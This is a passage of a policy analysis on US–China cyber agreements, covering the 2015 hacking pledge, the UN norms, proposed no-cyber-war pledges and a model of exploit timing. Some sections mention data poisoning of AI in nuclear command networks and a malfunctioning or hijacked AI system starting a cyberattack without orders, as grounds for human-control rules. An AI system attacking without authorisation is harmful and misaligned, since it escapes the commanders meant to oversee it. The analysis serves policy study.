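The Strategic Support Force was also created too late to explain the decline in hacking, although Xi had begun tightening his control well before then. He did so partly to stop soldiers and officials from using state resources for their own ends, which may have included some of the hacking. Lawfare, a website on national security law, therefore argued that American exposure of the hackers had helped Xi to discipline them. If that is right, the decline resulted more from cooperation between the two governments than from coercion.

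Better concealment is the hardest explanation to test, because a company cannot count the intrusions it misses. Segal and Laskai describe the possibility that China moved commercial spying from its military's hackers, who were relatively easy to detect, to more skilled ones at the Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service. Detected intrusions would then fall even if theft continued. FireEye could examine only the active groups it still detected. It found no coordinated change in their methods, and one group had used the same tools for two years against chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States.

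Some hackers may have shifted to targets in other countries. Segal and Laskai write that China reduced its operations against the United States but increased them elsewhere, particularly in Southeast Asia. One group in FireEye's study apparently stopped breaking into American organisations and went after targets in Taiwan, India and Japan. This shift cannot account for the whole decline, since FireEye's count fell across the United States and 25 other countries combined. However, most of its cases were American, and FireEye acknowledged that it could see more in some regions than in others.

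The dates suggest that the indictment and Xi's reforms did more than the agreement to start the decline, though the agreement may have helped it last.

### What American officials found in 2018

In March 2018, the Office of the US Trade Representative, which handles American trade negotiations, concluded that China was conducting and supporting theft from the networks of American companies. But in July, Inside Cybersecurity reported that the State Department was still "closely monitoring" whether China kept its commitments and would not comment on the specific allegations.

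In November, Attorney General Jeff Sessions made the accusation explicit, saying that China's 2015 commitment "has not been kept". The Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018) quotes him and cites evidence from several security companies. CrowdStrike saw Chinese state hacking increase in pace and volume, and FireEye reported that dormant groups had become active again. The targets included companies in cloud computing, AI, robotics and biomedicine. The intruders were using more generic tools, which left fewer traces of who they were.

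The office had an interest in defending its findings, since the United States had just imposed tariffs on about $200 billion of Chinese goods partly because of them. Some of its evidence is weak. It cites a survey in which 68 percent of professionals who respond to computer break-ins named China as the source of the cyberattacks they saw, but the survey measured opinion and did not count intrusions. It also describes at length an October 2018 indictment of Chinese intelligence officers and their hackers for trying to steal jet engine designs, but the intrusions in that indictment ended in May 2015, four months before the pledge.

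A more relevant indictment, from November 2017, charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security firm, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the navigation company Trimble for commercial advantage, in a campaign that continued into 2017. Because they worked for a private firm, the alleged hacking would breach the pledge only if the Chinese government directed or knowingly supported it.

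China rejected the accusations in a September 2018 white paper, dismissing the trade investigation's findings and calling the American measures "trade bullyism".

The most useful American statement came from Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official who had earlier run cybersecurity policy at the White House. He said in November 2018 that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, The Hill's *NSA official* reported. But he also said the number of attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015, according to the South China Morning Post. He gave no public figures, but the NSA can see much that private companies cannot, and an official accusing China had no obvious reason to volunteer that attacks had fallen. If he was right on both points, China had broken the pledge but was hacking less than it had before making it.

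### The China–Russia agreement

On 8 May 2015, four months before the Washington summit, Russia and China signed an agreement on "international information security". Some observers called it a non-aggression pact for cyberspace. It is a treaty, so it is formally stronger than the promise Xi made to Obama.

The nickname comes from Article 4, which Korzak (2015), in *The Next Level For Russia-China Cyberspace Cooperation?*, quotes in full. The article gives each country a right to protect its information resources "against misuse and unsanctioned interference, including computer attacks", and commits each not to do these things to the other. Korzak, a researcher at Stanford, thought the nickname might be an overstatement. The two governments could easily disagree about what counts as "misuse" or "unsanctioned interference", and she doubted how seriously they would apply the article, given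 how much they already hacked each other.

Much of the agreement covers matters other than non-aggression. It treats as a threat any information that could endanger a country's political system or its "spiritual, moral and cultural environment", which could include ordinary news reporting. It also supports a larger role for governments in running the internet. An analysis from the University of Washington argues that this shared belief in "cyber-sovereignty", rather than non-aggression, is the key element of the agreement.

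Russia and China were slow to carry out their cyber agreement. It provides for two consultations a year, but they seem to have taken a full year to name a lead contact each, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Despite Cyber Agreements, Russia and China Are Not as Close*. A US–China working group on cyber issues had met twice in less time.

The agreement did not stop the spying either. In mid to late 2015, FireEye saw suspected China-based groups send deceptive emails to what may have been Russian defence organisations, and to a Russian engineering company that serves the energy industry. FireEye did not list these attempts among its confirmed break-ins. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, security researchers again reported a Chinese espionage campaign against Russian defence research institutes.

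Such spying may violate Article 4, depending on whether it counts as "misuse" of information resources. Neither government has made a public issue of it. They may have decided that the partnership is worth more than the secrets, or each may want to keep spying on the other. A treaty between two friendly governments seems to have done less to curb espionage than a political pledge that one rival obtained from another by threatening sanctions.

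### The UN norms

In the UN report that Obama and Xi welcomed, government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, recommended 11 norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. One is that a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity that violates its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or keeps it from serving the public. Other norms include protecting the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents and reporting software flaws responsibly.

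The experts described the norms as voluntary and non-binding. A state does not break the law merely by ignoring one, although the same act may be illegal for another reason. The norms are also meant for peacetime. In war, the law of armed conflict applies, and under certain conditions it allows a military to attack a power station that supplies enemy forces.

Both limits soon mattered. In December 2015, a few months after the experts finished, hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia's expert had agreed to the norm on infrastructure, but Russian-backed forces were already fighting in eastern Ukraine, so it was debatable whether a peacetime norm applied. In February 2018, as Segal and Laskai recount, the United States and six other countries publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya, malicious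 code that had destroyed data on computers around the world. The norms are enforced only through public blame and any sanctions individual governments choose to add.

The norm on infrastructure has a more immediate gap for the United States and China. It covers damage and impairment, but pre-positioning causes neither, so it can continue without clearly violating the norm.

A later UN working group, open to every member state, reaffirmed the norms and finished in July 2025. Its members agreed to replace it with a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism, which was to begin organising itself by March 2026. They planned yearly meetings of all states, two specialised groups and a review conference every five years. The forum decides by consensus, so the United States, China and Russia can each block a result. According to Korzak, China and Russia have pressed for new international law on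 the subject, starting with a code of conduct they proposed in 2011, while American governments have generally preferred to apply existing rules.

### What each camp concludes

People who favour agreements point out that Chinese hacking of American companies fell and, on Joyce's account, stayed lower for at least three years. They think this required both a clear demand and a credible threat. To strengthen the threat, Segal and Laskai recommend that the United States and its allies jointly accuse China and sanction the companies that profit from stolen secrets, since the hackers themselves will probably never stand trial. One of their two explanations for the return of hacking also supports the case for agreements. By 2018, the Trump administration had imposed tariffs, restricted Chinese investment and blocked Chinese telecommunications companies, so Beijing may have seen little left to gain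 by keeping its pledge.

Sceptics prefer the other explanation, that China never meant to stop. They think it made the pledge to save Xi's visit, carried out a reorganisation it wanted anyway and handed the work to hackers less likely to get caught. Anyone who believes this has reason to rely less on promises. US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, moved in that direction in September 2018 with a strategy of disrupting hostile operations at their source.

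Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say what it intended, and either explanation is consistent with hacking that declined and then resumed. The sceptics are right that the pledge did not bind China once relations worsened. Joyce's second statement is harder for them to explain, unless the new hackers had become good enough to hide from the NSA as well.

Both camps should be careful about applying the experience of the 2015 agreement on trade-secret theft to a no-cyber-war pledge. Such theft was common enough for a security company to count it each month and see a change. American officials accuse China of hiding in power and water systems, but not of shutting them down, so a year without such an attack would not show that a pledge was working. The 2015 agreement also failed as relations got worse, and a promise not to attack infrastructure would matter most in a serious crisis.

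## What would a no-cyber-war pledge commit each side to?

A no-cyber-war pledge could forbid all cyberattacks between the United States and China, only a first attack, only attacks on named targets, or only attacks that an AI system starts without human permission. Nearly all current proposals are of the last two kinds, and most come from experts acting unofficially. These proposals would leave both militaries free to carry out many cyberattacks, and most would let each country's hackers stay hidden in the other's power grids.

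### A ban on every cyberattack

No government or named expert appears to have proposed that the two countries give up all cyberattacks on each other. The nearest official text is a set of principles from July 2026, in which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls on all countries to "jointly oppose acts of aggression through cyber means" and to avoid cyber conflicts, and rules out sabotage of critical infrastructure.

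The ministry's principles fall well short of a ban. They rest on the UN Charter, which allows self-defence, and a government that shuts down a rival's network can usually describe the attack as a response to something. The ministry also addressed the whole world and did not offer Washington the terms of a deal.

The reported American position in September was narrower still. According to TNW's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*, anonymous sources told Reuters that Washington wanted AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that helps stop AI-linked cyberattacks. That would place duties on companies but not on either country's military hackers.

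The strongest objection to a total ban is that it would apply in wartime. Suppose the two countries were fighting over Taiwan and the United States wanted to disable a Chinese radar. Under the ban, American hackers could not switch the radar off, but the air force could still bomb it and kill the crew. Perkovich and colleagues point out that cyber operations appeal to governments partly because they are non-lethal and their effects are often temporary.

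A pledge that applied only in peacetime would avoid this problem. Colin Kahl, who leads the American side of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, suggests a similar limit for weapons in general in his contribution to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Under his proposal, a person would have to authorise any use of weapons when the two militaries meet in peacetime, for example when a fighter jet intercepts a patrol aircraft. But a peacetime rule stops applying in a conflict, when it would matter most, and the two sides may disagree about whether a blockade or an exchange of fire at sea has ended the peace.

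A government also can't easily promise not to use weapons it doesn't admit to having. When Perkovich and colleagues wrote in 2021, the United States insisted that little was possible until China acknowledged its offensive cyber capabilities. China wanted the United States to acknowledge that US capabilities were superior and could threaten China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike.

### A promise not to strike first

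In 2015, American and Chinese officials discussed promising not to be the first to use cyberweapons against each other's infrastructure, but the main proposals of 2026 do not include such a promise. China has pledged since 1964 never to be the first to use nuclear weapons.

A pledge not to attack first is harder to apply to computer networks than to nuclear weapons. Everyone would know which country had used a nuclear weapon first, but the two sides may not agree on which cyberattack came first, or whether there was one. Suppose American operators find Chinese hackers using a rented server to prepare a break-in at a US port, and wipe the server. The Chinese hackers have not disrupted anything yet, so strictly speaking the Americans have carried out the first cyberattack. Washington would call it defence, in keeping with US Cyber Command's 2018 strategy. Jiang writes that Chinese strategists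 have long worried that such American operations could turn into broader attacks on China.

A third country could also trick one side into retaliating against the other. Perkovich and colleagues describe a cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in which the intruders left forged traces of North Korean code. Investigators eventually attributed the attack to Russia. Before they did, the United States might have thought it was free to retaliate against North Korea, even if it had promised not to strike first.

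The two sides would also have to decide whether the pledge covers allies. Anne Neuberger told WYSO about Chinese pre-positioning in Japan and the Philippines, and also named Singapore, Taiwan and Australia. If the pledge covered only the United States and China, China could still cut the power to a Japanese port that American warships use. The United States would probably want its allies included, but Beijing would be unlikely to sign a document that listed Taiwan as a protected country, since it claims the island as its own territory. Sun Chenghao has suggested extending the 2024 principle on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. If a cyber pledge were extended to the same countries, it would cover two American allies, but none of those in Asia.

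### Red lines around civilian infrastructure

A pledge that protected only a few named targets would avoid some of these problems, because each military could still attack everything else. Civilian infrastructure is a popular choice, but the people who propose it want quite different commitments.

Neuberger's red line against disruptive intrusions is an American warning to China, and she does not propose any American promise in return. Her line would allow an intruder to hide in a power grid for years, as long as it disrupted nothing. Vish (2026), in *Cyber Redlines and China*, goes further and wants Chinese military hackers out of American power grids, water plants and transport systems, whether or not they have disrupted anything.

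Beijing would have its own demands. In March 2026, media reported that the US Department of War was discussing partnerships with leading AI companies, whose systems would automatically scout China's power facilities and other sensitive networks so that the United States could attack them in a conflict. *Beijing expresses concerns over US plan to partner with AI firms* (Zhao, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, describes the Chinese government's protest. If the reports are right, both militaries want the same kind of access, and a warning that binds only China is unlikely to become an agreement.

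*Before parity*, an April 2026 essay in China Books Review, proposes restraint on both sides. The United States would reaffirm its red lines against Chinese targeting of civilian infrastructure and commit itself to the same restraint. The essay doesn't explain whether "targeting" includes pre-positioning. Jiang also wants critical infrastructure protected, naming energy, finance and healthcare.

The most unusual proposal, from Fei (2026) in *Trump and Xi Should Talk About Worms*, is to limit the use of AI-enabled worms against civilian systems and critical infrastructure. A worm is malicious code that copies itself from one computer to the next without further orders, and an AI-enabled one could change its method of attack as it spread. Russia aimed the NotPetya worm at Ukraine in 2017, but it reached at least 2,000 organisations in more than 60 countries, including Russia, and caused over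 $10 billion in damage.

NotPetya shows why a list of protected targets may not be enough. A government that intends to keep its promise not to attack hospitals could release a worm against a legitimate military target, and the worm could still spread to hospitals. Limits on worms should also be easier to accept than limits on targets, because a worm can damage the country that released it.

### The defensive catch-up period

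*Before parity* also proposes an AI-specific measure, a "defensive catch-up period" whenever a new model exceeds the capability of the best existing models by a defined threshold. The United States would observe it first, since the essay assumes an American lead, and Beijing would commit to do the same if one of its models moved ahead.

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April had a similar purpose. According to the essay, Anthropic's founder expected Chinese and open-source developers to match the model within six to twelve months. A longer catch-up period would have little point, because these rivals would have a comparable tool by then.

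However, the essay does not specify how long the period should last, who would decide that a model had crossed the threshold, or what the leading country would have to refrain from doing. The last omission is the most serious, because if the rule only delays public release, the leading country's government can use the model for cyber operations while everyone else waits. The NSA was reportedly already using Mythos Preview in April. To protect China, the period would have to bind the NSA as well as Anthropic, and the NSA would have to refrain from exploiting software flaws while their makers fixed them.

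China would still benefit from a period that bound only the company, because Chinese organisations use much of the same software as everyone else and would receive the patches. Because trust is limited, deeper cooperation would depend on measurable changes in China's cyber behaviour. Full talks on governing such models would probably have to wait until China had comparable ones.

### Why so many proposals start with nuclear command

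Nuclear command, control and communications get the most attention because misreading an intrusion there could have the worst consequences. During a standoff over Taiwan, if Chinese technicians found foreign code on a computer that passes radar data to the missile forces, commanders would have to consider whether the United States was about to strike and wanted to blind them first.

Leaders would have even less time to decide if China could launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect incoming missiles but before any land. The Pentagon assesses that China is building sensors that would give it this option. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* reports that analysts at China's National University of Defense Technology argue that AI-enabled cyberattacks could paralyse nuclear systems so quickly that they would increase the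 pressure to use the weapons in a crisis. Chinese experts also have in mind the precedent of the Bush and Obama administrations' attempts to sabotage North Korea's nuclear programme with cyberattacks.

A promise about nuclear networks would also build on existing political agreement, since the two countries have endorsed the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. Tsinghua CISS, the Chinese centre in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, argues that both sides should deepen such principles before rushing into substantive military talks, because their strategic capabilities are so sensitive.

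The proposals forbid different things, though they sound alike. Kahl would add to the 2024 principle a promise not to use AI to "interfere with" the other country's nuclear command systems. Read literally, this would allow hackers to interfere with those systems without AI. That gap should shrink as AI becomes part of most cyber operations. A larger uncertainty is whether "interfere" includes espionage that copies data without changing anything.

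In a paper on arms control, Jiang suggested that the two countries refrain from attacking the AI systems inside each other's nuclear command networks. This would rule out data poisoning, in which an attacker feeds an AI system false information so that it produces wrong results. An attack on an ordinary radio link in the same network would not break such a pledge.

Jiang and Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, made further proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026. A Reuters report published in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, describes them. Sisson argues that only humans should be authorized to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes that AI should never attack nuclear command systems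 on its own. Both rules would let a general order such an attack, but are meant to prevent a malfunctioning or hijacked AI system from starting one when the victim cannot tell whether anybody ordered it. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

In 2021 Perkovich and colleagues considered the broadest and oldest of the proposed pledges, a formal commitment not to conduct any cyber intrusion into the core of the other side's nuclear command system. It would forbid espionage as well as attacks, with or without AI. The Chinese participants in their dialogue generally welcomed such restraint, while the American experts mostly found it inadvisable or impractical.

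The Americans had a serious argument for allowing espionage inside nuclear command systems. In a crisis, it can show that the other side is not preparing to launch, and without it a country has to guess. But this argument is much stronger for the country that spies more successfully and has more weapons. China has a smaller force and believes American hackers are superior, so it has more to gain if both sides stay out of these systems.

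### Talks without a pledge

Some supporters of talks don't ask for any promise about cyberattacks. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by two researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged Trump to reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons. It also recommended that specialists work out what this means in practice and that the talks expand to conventional weapons. It raises the question of what should happen when an AI system launches a cyberattack against the wrong target, but leaves the answer to the negotiators. It cites China's record on the 2015 agreement as a reason for vigilance. According to Tech Policy Press's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, had similarly modest aims for the May summit: official channels, non-binding safety guidelines and some sharing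 of information about incidents.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against treating the official dialogue as an arms control negotiation over mutual limits on AI. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst discussed in the paper, also expects no arms control but thinks the two governments could define red lines as part of a mechanism for managing crises.

The term "red line" has several meanings in this debate. Neuberger uses it to mean a warning to an adversary. Sun uses it to mean a military use of AI that all major powers agree to avoid, much like a taboo. Xiao Qian of the Tsinghua centre uses it for subjects so sensitive that the two countries should not try to cooperate on them. An announcement that American and Chinese officials had agreed on red lines would not, by itself, show whether either side had given anything up.

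### Systems that serve two kinds of war

Any promise about nuclear command systems has to identify those systems, which is difficult because many also serve conventional forces. This problem is known as entanglement. An American commander who disables a Chinese communications satellite to confuse a naval fleet may unintentionally cut the link to a nuclear missile unit as well.

Perkovich and colleagues suggest several ways to define the protected core, all with drawbacks. The two sides could agree on a general description, such as "satellites that detect missile launches". This reveals no secrets, but they could still argue about any satellite that also does something else. Or each side could give the other a list of protected systems. This would settle most arguments, but it would also reveal to the adversary's military which systems matter most, and the adversary may treat everything left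 off the list as a permitted target.

Under the last option, which needs no list, a country that found an intruder in a system it considered vital would tell the other government, and that government would be expected to withdraw at once. Undetected intruders would remain, though, and a government might call almost any network vital to get rid of ordinary spies. Reporting an intrusion would also reveal that the government had detected it. Even so, this is probably the most practical of the three options, because a government discloses a system's importance only after its rival has got inside.

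Entanglement is also growing. The United States is replacing old analogue nuclear command equipment with digital systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) explains that this work has to fit in with a joint command network for all the armed services and with "hybrid" arrangements of satellites. The report predicts greater speed and resilience, but also new vulnerabilities to cyberattack. Any list of protected systems would need regular revision, and each revision would show the other side what had changed.

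Jiang acknowledges that nuclear command networks may be widely spread out and contain many civilian parts, so he wants the two countries to explore how to identify shared parts and avoid attacking those where an attack could cause a misunderstanding. Sun is more doubtful. Discussing missiles, bombers and shared satellite channels, he argues that technically separating nuclear from conventional equipment may be impractical or even counterproductive, and that the two countries should get better at judging each other's intentions as events unfold.

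Governments also don't fully understand their own nuclear command networks. Engineers have modified these networks piecemeal over many years, and Perkovich and colleagues report that even the few people with clearance to see them find them hard to understand. The officials who run the networks also have little contact with those who run cyber operations. A military hacker could break the pledge by accident by entering a protected system without knowing it was protected.

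Satellites may be the easiest place to begin. Perkovich and colleagues suggest a separate promise not to target space-based assets of particular strategic importance. Other countries can already observe a missile-warning satellite in orbit, so listing it reveals less than listing a bunker or a cable. The promise would also have to cover the ground stations that control the satellite and receive its data, since hackers would probably attack those first.

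### One hidden account, seven promises

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the pledge's wording. A power company in the western United States finds an unauthorized account, created seven months earlier, on the computers that open and close its switches. The intruder has mapped the network and logs in every few weeks, apparently to check that the password still works, but has never switched anything off. The company supplies 200,000 homes, two hospitals and an air force base that handles transport aircraft and has a ground station for receiving data from missile-warning satellites. Investigators correctly trace the account to Chinese military hackers, who used AI agents on a commander's orders.

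| What the two countries have promised | Does the hidden account break the promise? | Would cutting the power break it? |
|---|---|---|
| No cyberattacks | No | Yes |
| No first use of cyberattacks | No | Yes, unless the United States had struck first |
| No disruption of civilian infrastructure | No | Yes, unless the base makes the grid a military target |
| No pre-positioning in civilian infrastructure | Yes, if the grid counts as civilian | The hackers had already broken it |
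| No intrusion into core NC3 | Only if the grid counts as core | Only if the grid counts as core |
| No use of AI to interfere with NC3 | Probably not | Only if the grid counts as NC3 and AI helped to cut the power |
| No AI-enabled attack on important infrastructure without a human decision | No | No, if a commander gave the order |

The hidden account clearly breaks only the promise that Vish's demand would require, and even then China could point to the base and deny that the grid is purely civilian. Whether the account breaks the promises about nuclear command depends on how far the protected system extends. Perkovich and colleagues count power supplies as part of NC3 because the rest cannot work without them, but they class these as auxiliary and would protect only the core systems. The grid therefore probably falls outside their proposal, although American officials who found the account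 would be tempted to argue otherwise.

China could also answer that its hackers were only spying. Since the victim usually cannot disprove this, a ban on pre-positioning would have to forbid all intrusions into the computers that control the grid. This may sacrifice less intelligence than it seems, because those computers mostly reveal how to operate the grid or shut it down, rather than the secrets governments badly want from foreign ministries and weapons laboratories. The two countries could put grid computers off limits and keep spying nearly everywhere else.

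The main sacrifice would be military, because serious cyberattacks need long preparation inside the target. A country that gives up pre-positioning in power grids also gives up most of its ability to shut them down in a war. If the United States is preparing the same kind of access in China, its commanders would lose an option too. Because this promise would do the most to limit the activity that worries American officials, it is also among the hardest to obtain.

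A government could keep its own pledge but let a private contractor or criminal gang carry out cyberattacks. Perkovich and colleagues therefore suggest that each government commit to controlling people under its direction, people who operate from its territory, people who use tools it developed, and allies over whom it has considerable influence. The American experts in their dialogue stressed that both countries had an interest in such a commitment, while the Chinese experts doubted that it was feasible in the political climate of the time.

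The commitment on territory would be the most useful for protecting the power grid, because the United States would need to prove only that the intruder worked from China, not that Beijing gave an order. The commitments on tools and allies are harder to keep, because a government cannot recall code once others have copied it, and Washington does not command Japan's or Britain's hackers.

### What counts as human control?

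The proposals by Sisson and Jiang depend on a human decision, as does the military AI agreement that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how that agreement will work. "Human control" has at least three plausible meanings in a cyberattack.

Suppose a war has begun and the hackers with the hidden account receive orders to black out the air base. Under the strictest meaning, an officer approves each action, so the AI agent has to ask before it opens a particular switch. Under a looser meaning, the officer approves the campaign as a whole. She orders the agent to cut the base's power by midnight, and it decides which substations to shut down, which passwords to use and what to do when the company's engineers try to stop it. Under the loosest meaning, the agent may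 start on its own when certain conditions are met, while an officer watches and can stop it.

Military writers call the strictest form of supervision "human in the loop" and the loosest "human on the loop". With a "human out of the loop", nobody supervises the system while it works. Approving a campaign doesn't fit neatly under any of these labels, because a person makes the main decision and a machine makes the hundreds that follow. Yet this may be the most likely arrangement for cyberattacks, because AI agents work too fast for an officer to review every step.

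American policy allows each of these meanings. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The level of judgment appropriate for a missile that takes an hour to reach its target may be impossible for one that defends a ship.

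The language in China's military newspaper, the People's Liberation Army Daily, is firmer. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched its articles by keyword and found 45 from 2018 and 153 from 2025 that gave the human commander the final decision over AI-enabled operations, or the responsibility for that decision. The newspaper's position is that only a person can bear responsibility for war, but that commanders may delegate limited autonomy to machines as long as they keep the authority to intervene. A commander's approval of a campaign would therefore be enough under this position too. Lim cautions that these articles show the position the military has authorised, not what its officers believe.

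Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because otherwise the two countries could use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. The experts have not managed to write one. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, a product of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, gives separate American and Chinese definitions so that each side can understand what the other means. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that the two teams did agree that AI-enabled weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". The "or" leaves open the hardest question, which is whether a human must make decisions about an attack or can merely oversee it. Russia further complicates the problem, since the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* describes all three powers rapidly adding AI to their nuclear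 infrastructure without agreeing on what meaningful human control is.

Even the strictest meaning of human control may achieve little if the person approves whatever the machine recommends. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September that "the approval button alone" does not demonstrate control. She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could notice a wrong recommendation and intervene in time. Sun likewise argues that the person's role is often symbolic in systems nominally under human control. To make that role meaningful, a pledge would have to require that the officer have enough time, enough information and a real chance to refuse. Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics who spoke at the same hearing, would also ask whether investigators can audit the system's decisions afterwards.

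Military planners may object that waiting for a person means losing to a faster enemy. This is a good argument for defence, where a program may have to disconnect an infected computer within seconds, but Sisson's rule applies only to starting an attack, so neither country would have to slow down its defences. The argument is much weaker for the attacks she wants to restrict. An attack on a nuclear command system or a power grid usually takes months to prepare, so giving a commander a few more minutes to decide would make very little difference.

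Perkovich and colleagues suggest that senior leaders in each country should have to authorise any cyber operation that targets nuclear command systems. Each government could adopt this rule alone and in secret, and it would probably stop some operations whose risks only a few specialists had considered. In China, very few people might hold this authority. Lim reports that purges have left the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, with only two members, one of whom is Xi.

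Such a public promise would also change how the victim would interpret an intrusion. Today, Chinese officials who find American code in a nuclear command network can hope that an overeager officer put it there. If the United States had promised that only the president could approve such an operation, Chinese officials would have to conclude either that the president had ordered it or that the promise was worthless.

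## Why is it costly to reveal a cyber capability?

A cyber capability can lose most of its use once the other side learns of it. If China revealed a zero-day, the software's maker could write a patch. If China admitted to having a hidden account at a power company, the company would quickly delete the account. By contrast, if China told the United States that it had 100 missiles in a certain desert, American planners would learn where to aim, but China could still launch them.

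Arms control for missiles has relied on openness. The same openness about cyber capabilities would destroy much of what it revealed. How much a government would lose by disclosing a capability depends largely on how long it would otherwise have stayed secret.

### When to use a secret exploit

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, asked when a government should use a weakness it has found in a rival's computers, given that using it may give it away. Their model deals with a "resource", which means everything needed to exploit a particular weakness in a particular target. That could include several zero-days, or an insider with a password. The model has three main quantities:

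- Stealth (S) is the probability that the resource will still work next year if the government uses it now.
- Persistence (P) is the probability that it will still work next year if the government does not use it.
- The stakes (s) are what the government would gain by using it today. The government knows today's stakes and how often high and low stakes occur, but not when the next high ones will come.

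The government chooses a threshold, T, and uses the resource whenever the stakes reach it. A low threshold means using the resource often but risks wasting it on a minor dispute a year before a war, while a high threshold risks somebody patching the flaw before the government uses the resource.

If the government uses the resource, it gets an average gain of G(T), and with probability S it still has the resource next year. If it waits, it gets nothing now and still has the resource with probability P. A discount, w, makes next year's gains worth less than today's. Axelrod and Iliev weight the two cases by how often each occurs and solve for V, the total value of owning the resource:

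V = Pr(s ≥ T) · G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) · w(P − S)]

Pr(s ≥ T) is the probability that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year. The best threshold maximizes V.

In their main example, a die roll sets each year's stakes, from 1 to 6. The discount factor is 0.9, and using the resource halves its chance of surviving the year. A long-lived exploit with a persistence of 0.9 therefore has a stealth of 0.45. With a threshold of 3, the government uses the exploit when the roll is 3 or higher, on average four years out of six, for an average gain of 4.5. The top of the formula is 4/6 × 4.5 = 3 and the bottom is 0.19 + 0.27 = 0.46, so the value is 3 / 0.46 = 6.52. Using the exploit every year would lower the value to 5.88, and saving it for a 6 would lower it to 3.88.

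A short-lived exploit, with a persistence of 0.2 and a stealth of 0.1, is worth only 3.85. The government should use it immediately, however low the stakes, because it will probably be useless next year.

It also makes sense to wait when a few rare events matter far more than the rest, as is broadly true of relations between the United States and China. If the possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, then under the formula it is best to save the long-lived exploit for a 16 or a 32. An American power company can therefore learn very little from a quiet decade about what Chinese hackers could do to it during a war over Taiwan. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging one's own vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low.

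Before AI tools, many exploits probably lasted a long time. Axelrod and Iliev cite research on the Chrome and Firefox browsers that found only about 3 to 5 percent of several hundred flaws were independently rediscovered within three years. They conclude that an exploit for one of those flaws would have had a persistence close to 1. Stealth could be high too, since the average zero-day attack lasted 312 days.

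### The price of telling a rival

Axelrod and Iliev do not discuss disclosure under an agreement, but their model can easily be extended to it. Telling a rival about a flaw is like using it with stealth close to zero, except that the gain is political. Stealth would still be above zero because patching takes time. One study they cite found that about 30 percent of published flaws still had no patch after a month.

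A government that reveals an exploit in a year when it has no reason to attack loses the value of keeping it until next year, which is w × P × V.

| | Long-lived exploit | Short-lived exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Stealth if used | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Best threshold for use | 3 | 1 |
| Value of owning it | 6.52 | 3.85 |
| Value lost by disclosing it | 5.28 | 0.69 |

The government would disclose the long-lived exploit only if the political gain exceeded what it would gain by using the exploit in a year with stakes of 5. It would lose less by disclosing the short-lived exploit than it would gain by using that exploit in the least important year. If the stakes run from 1 to 32, the loss from disclosing the long-lived exploit rises to about 20, nearly twice the stakes of an average year.

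The numbers are only illustrative. A real government would have to guess the persistence of each exploit, and Axelrod and Iliev say the greatest need is a better understanding of how to estimate the gains and losses from using one. Their model also has only one player. It leaves out what the rival might disclose in return and the harm to the government's own citizens if they use the same flawed software.

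Axelrod and Iliev's example of a government using an advantage too early is a trade embargo. In September 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, China stopped exporting rare earths, materials that electronics manufacturers need. China controlled 97 percent of world exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in mines elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved this power for a more important dispute, because it would have lasted for years if unused. They also thought China could not do this again, which was probably too strong, since rare earths were on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in 2026. A cyber capability can be lost faster, because a software company can often fix a flaw in weeks, while importers needed years to build mines.

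### If AI finds flaws faster

Axelrod and Iliev also considered what happens when people search harder for flaws. They had in mind the market for zero-days, where the best reportedly sold for more than $100,000 and the US government was the biggest buyer. More searching makes someone else more likely to find a given flaw and report it. This reduces the exploit's persistence, which lowers its price and means its owner should use it sooner and at lower stakes.

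This reasoning long predates AI models that can find flaws in large numbers, but it should still apply. If AI cut the persistence of the long-lived exploit from 0.9 to 0.5, and its stealth in proportion, the exploit's value would fall from 6.52 to 4.52. The loss from disclosing it would fall further, from 5.28 to 2.03. Governments would have less reason to hoard exploits. A government would lose even less by revealing one if its own AI could find a replacement overnight.

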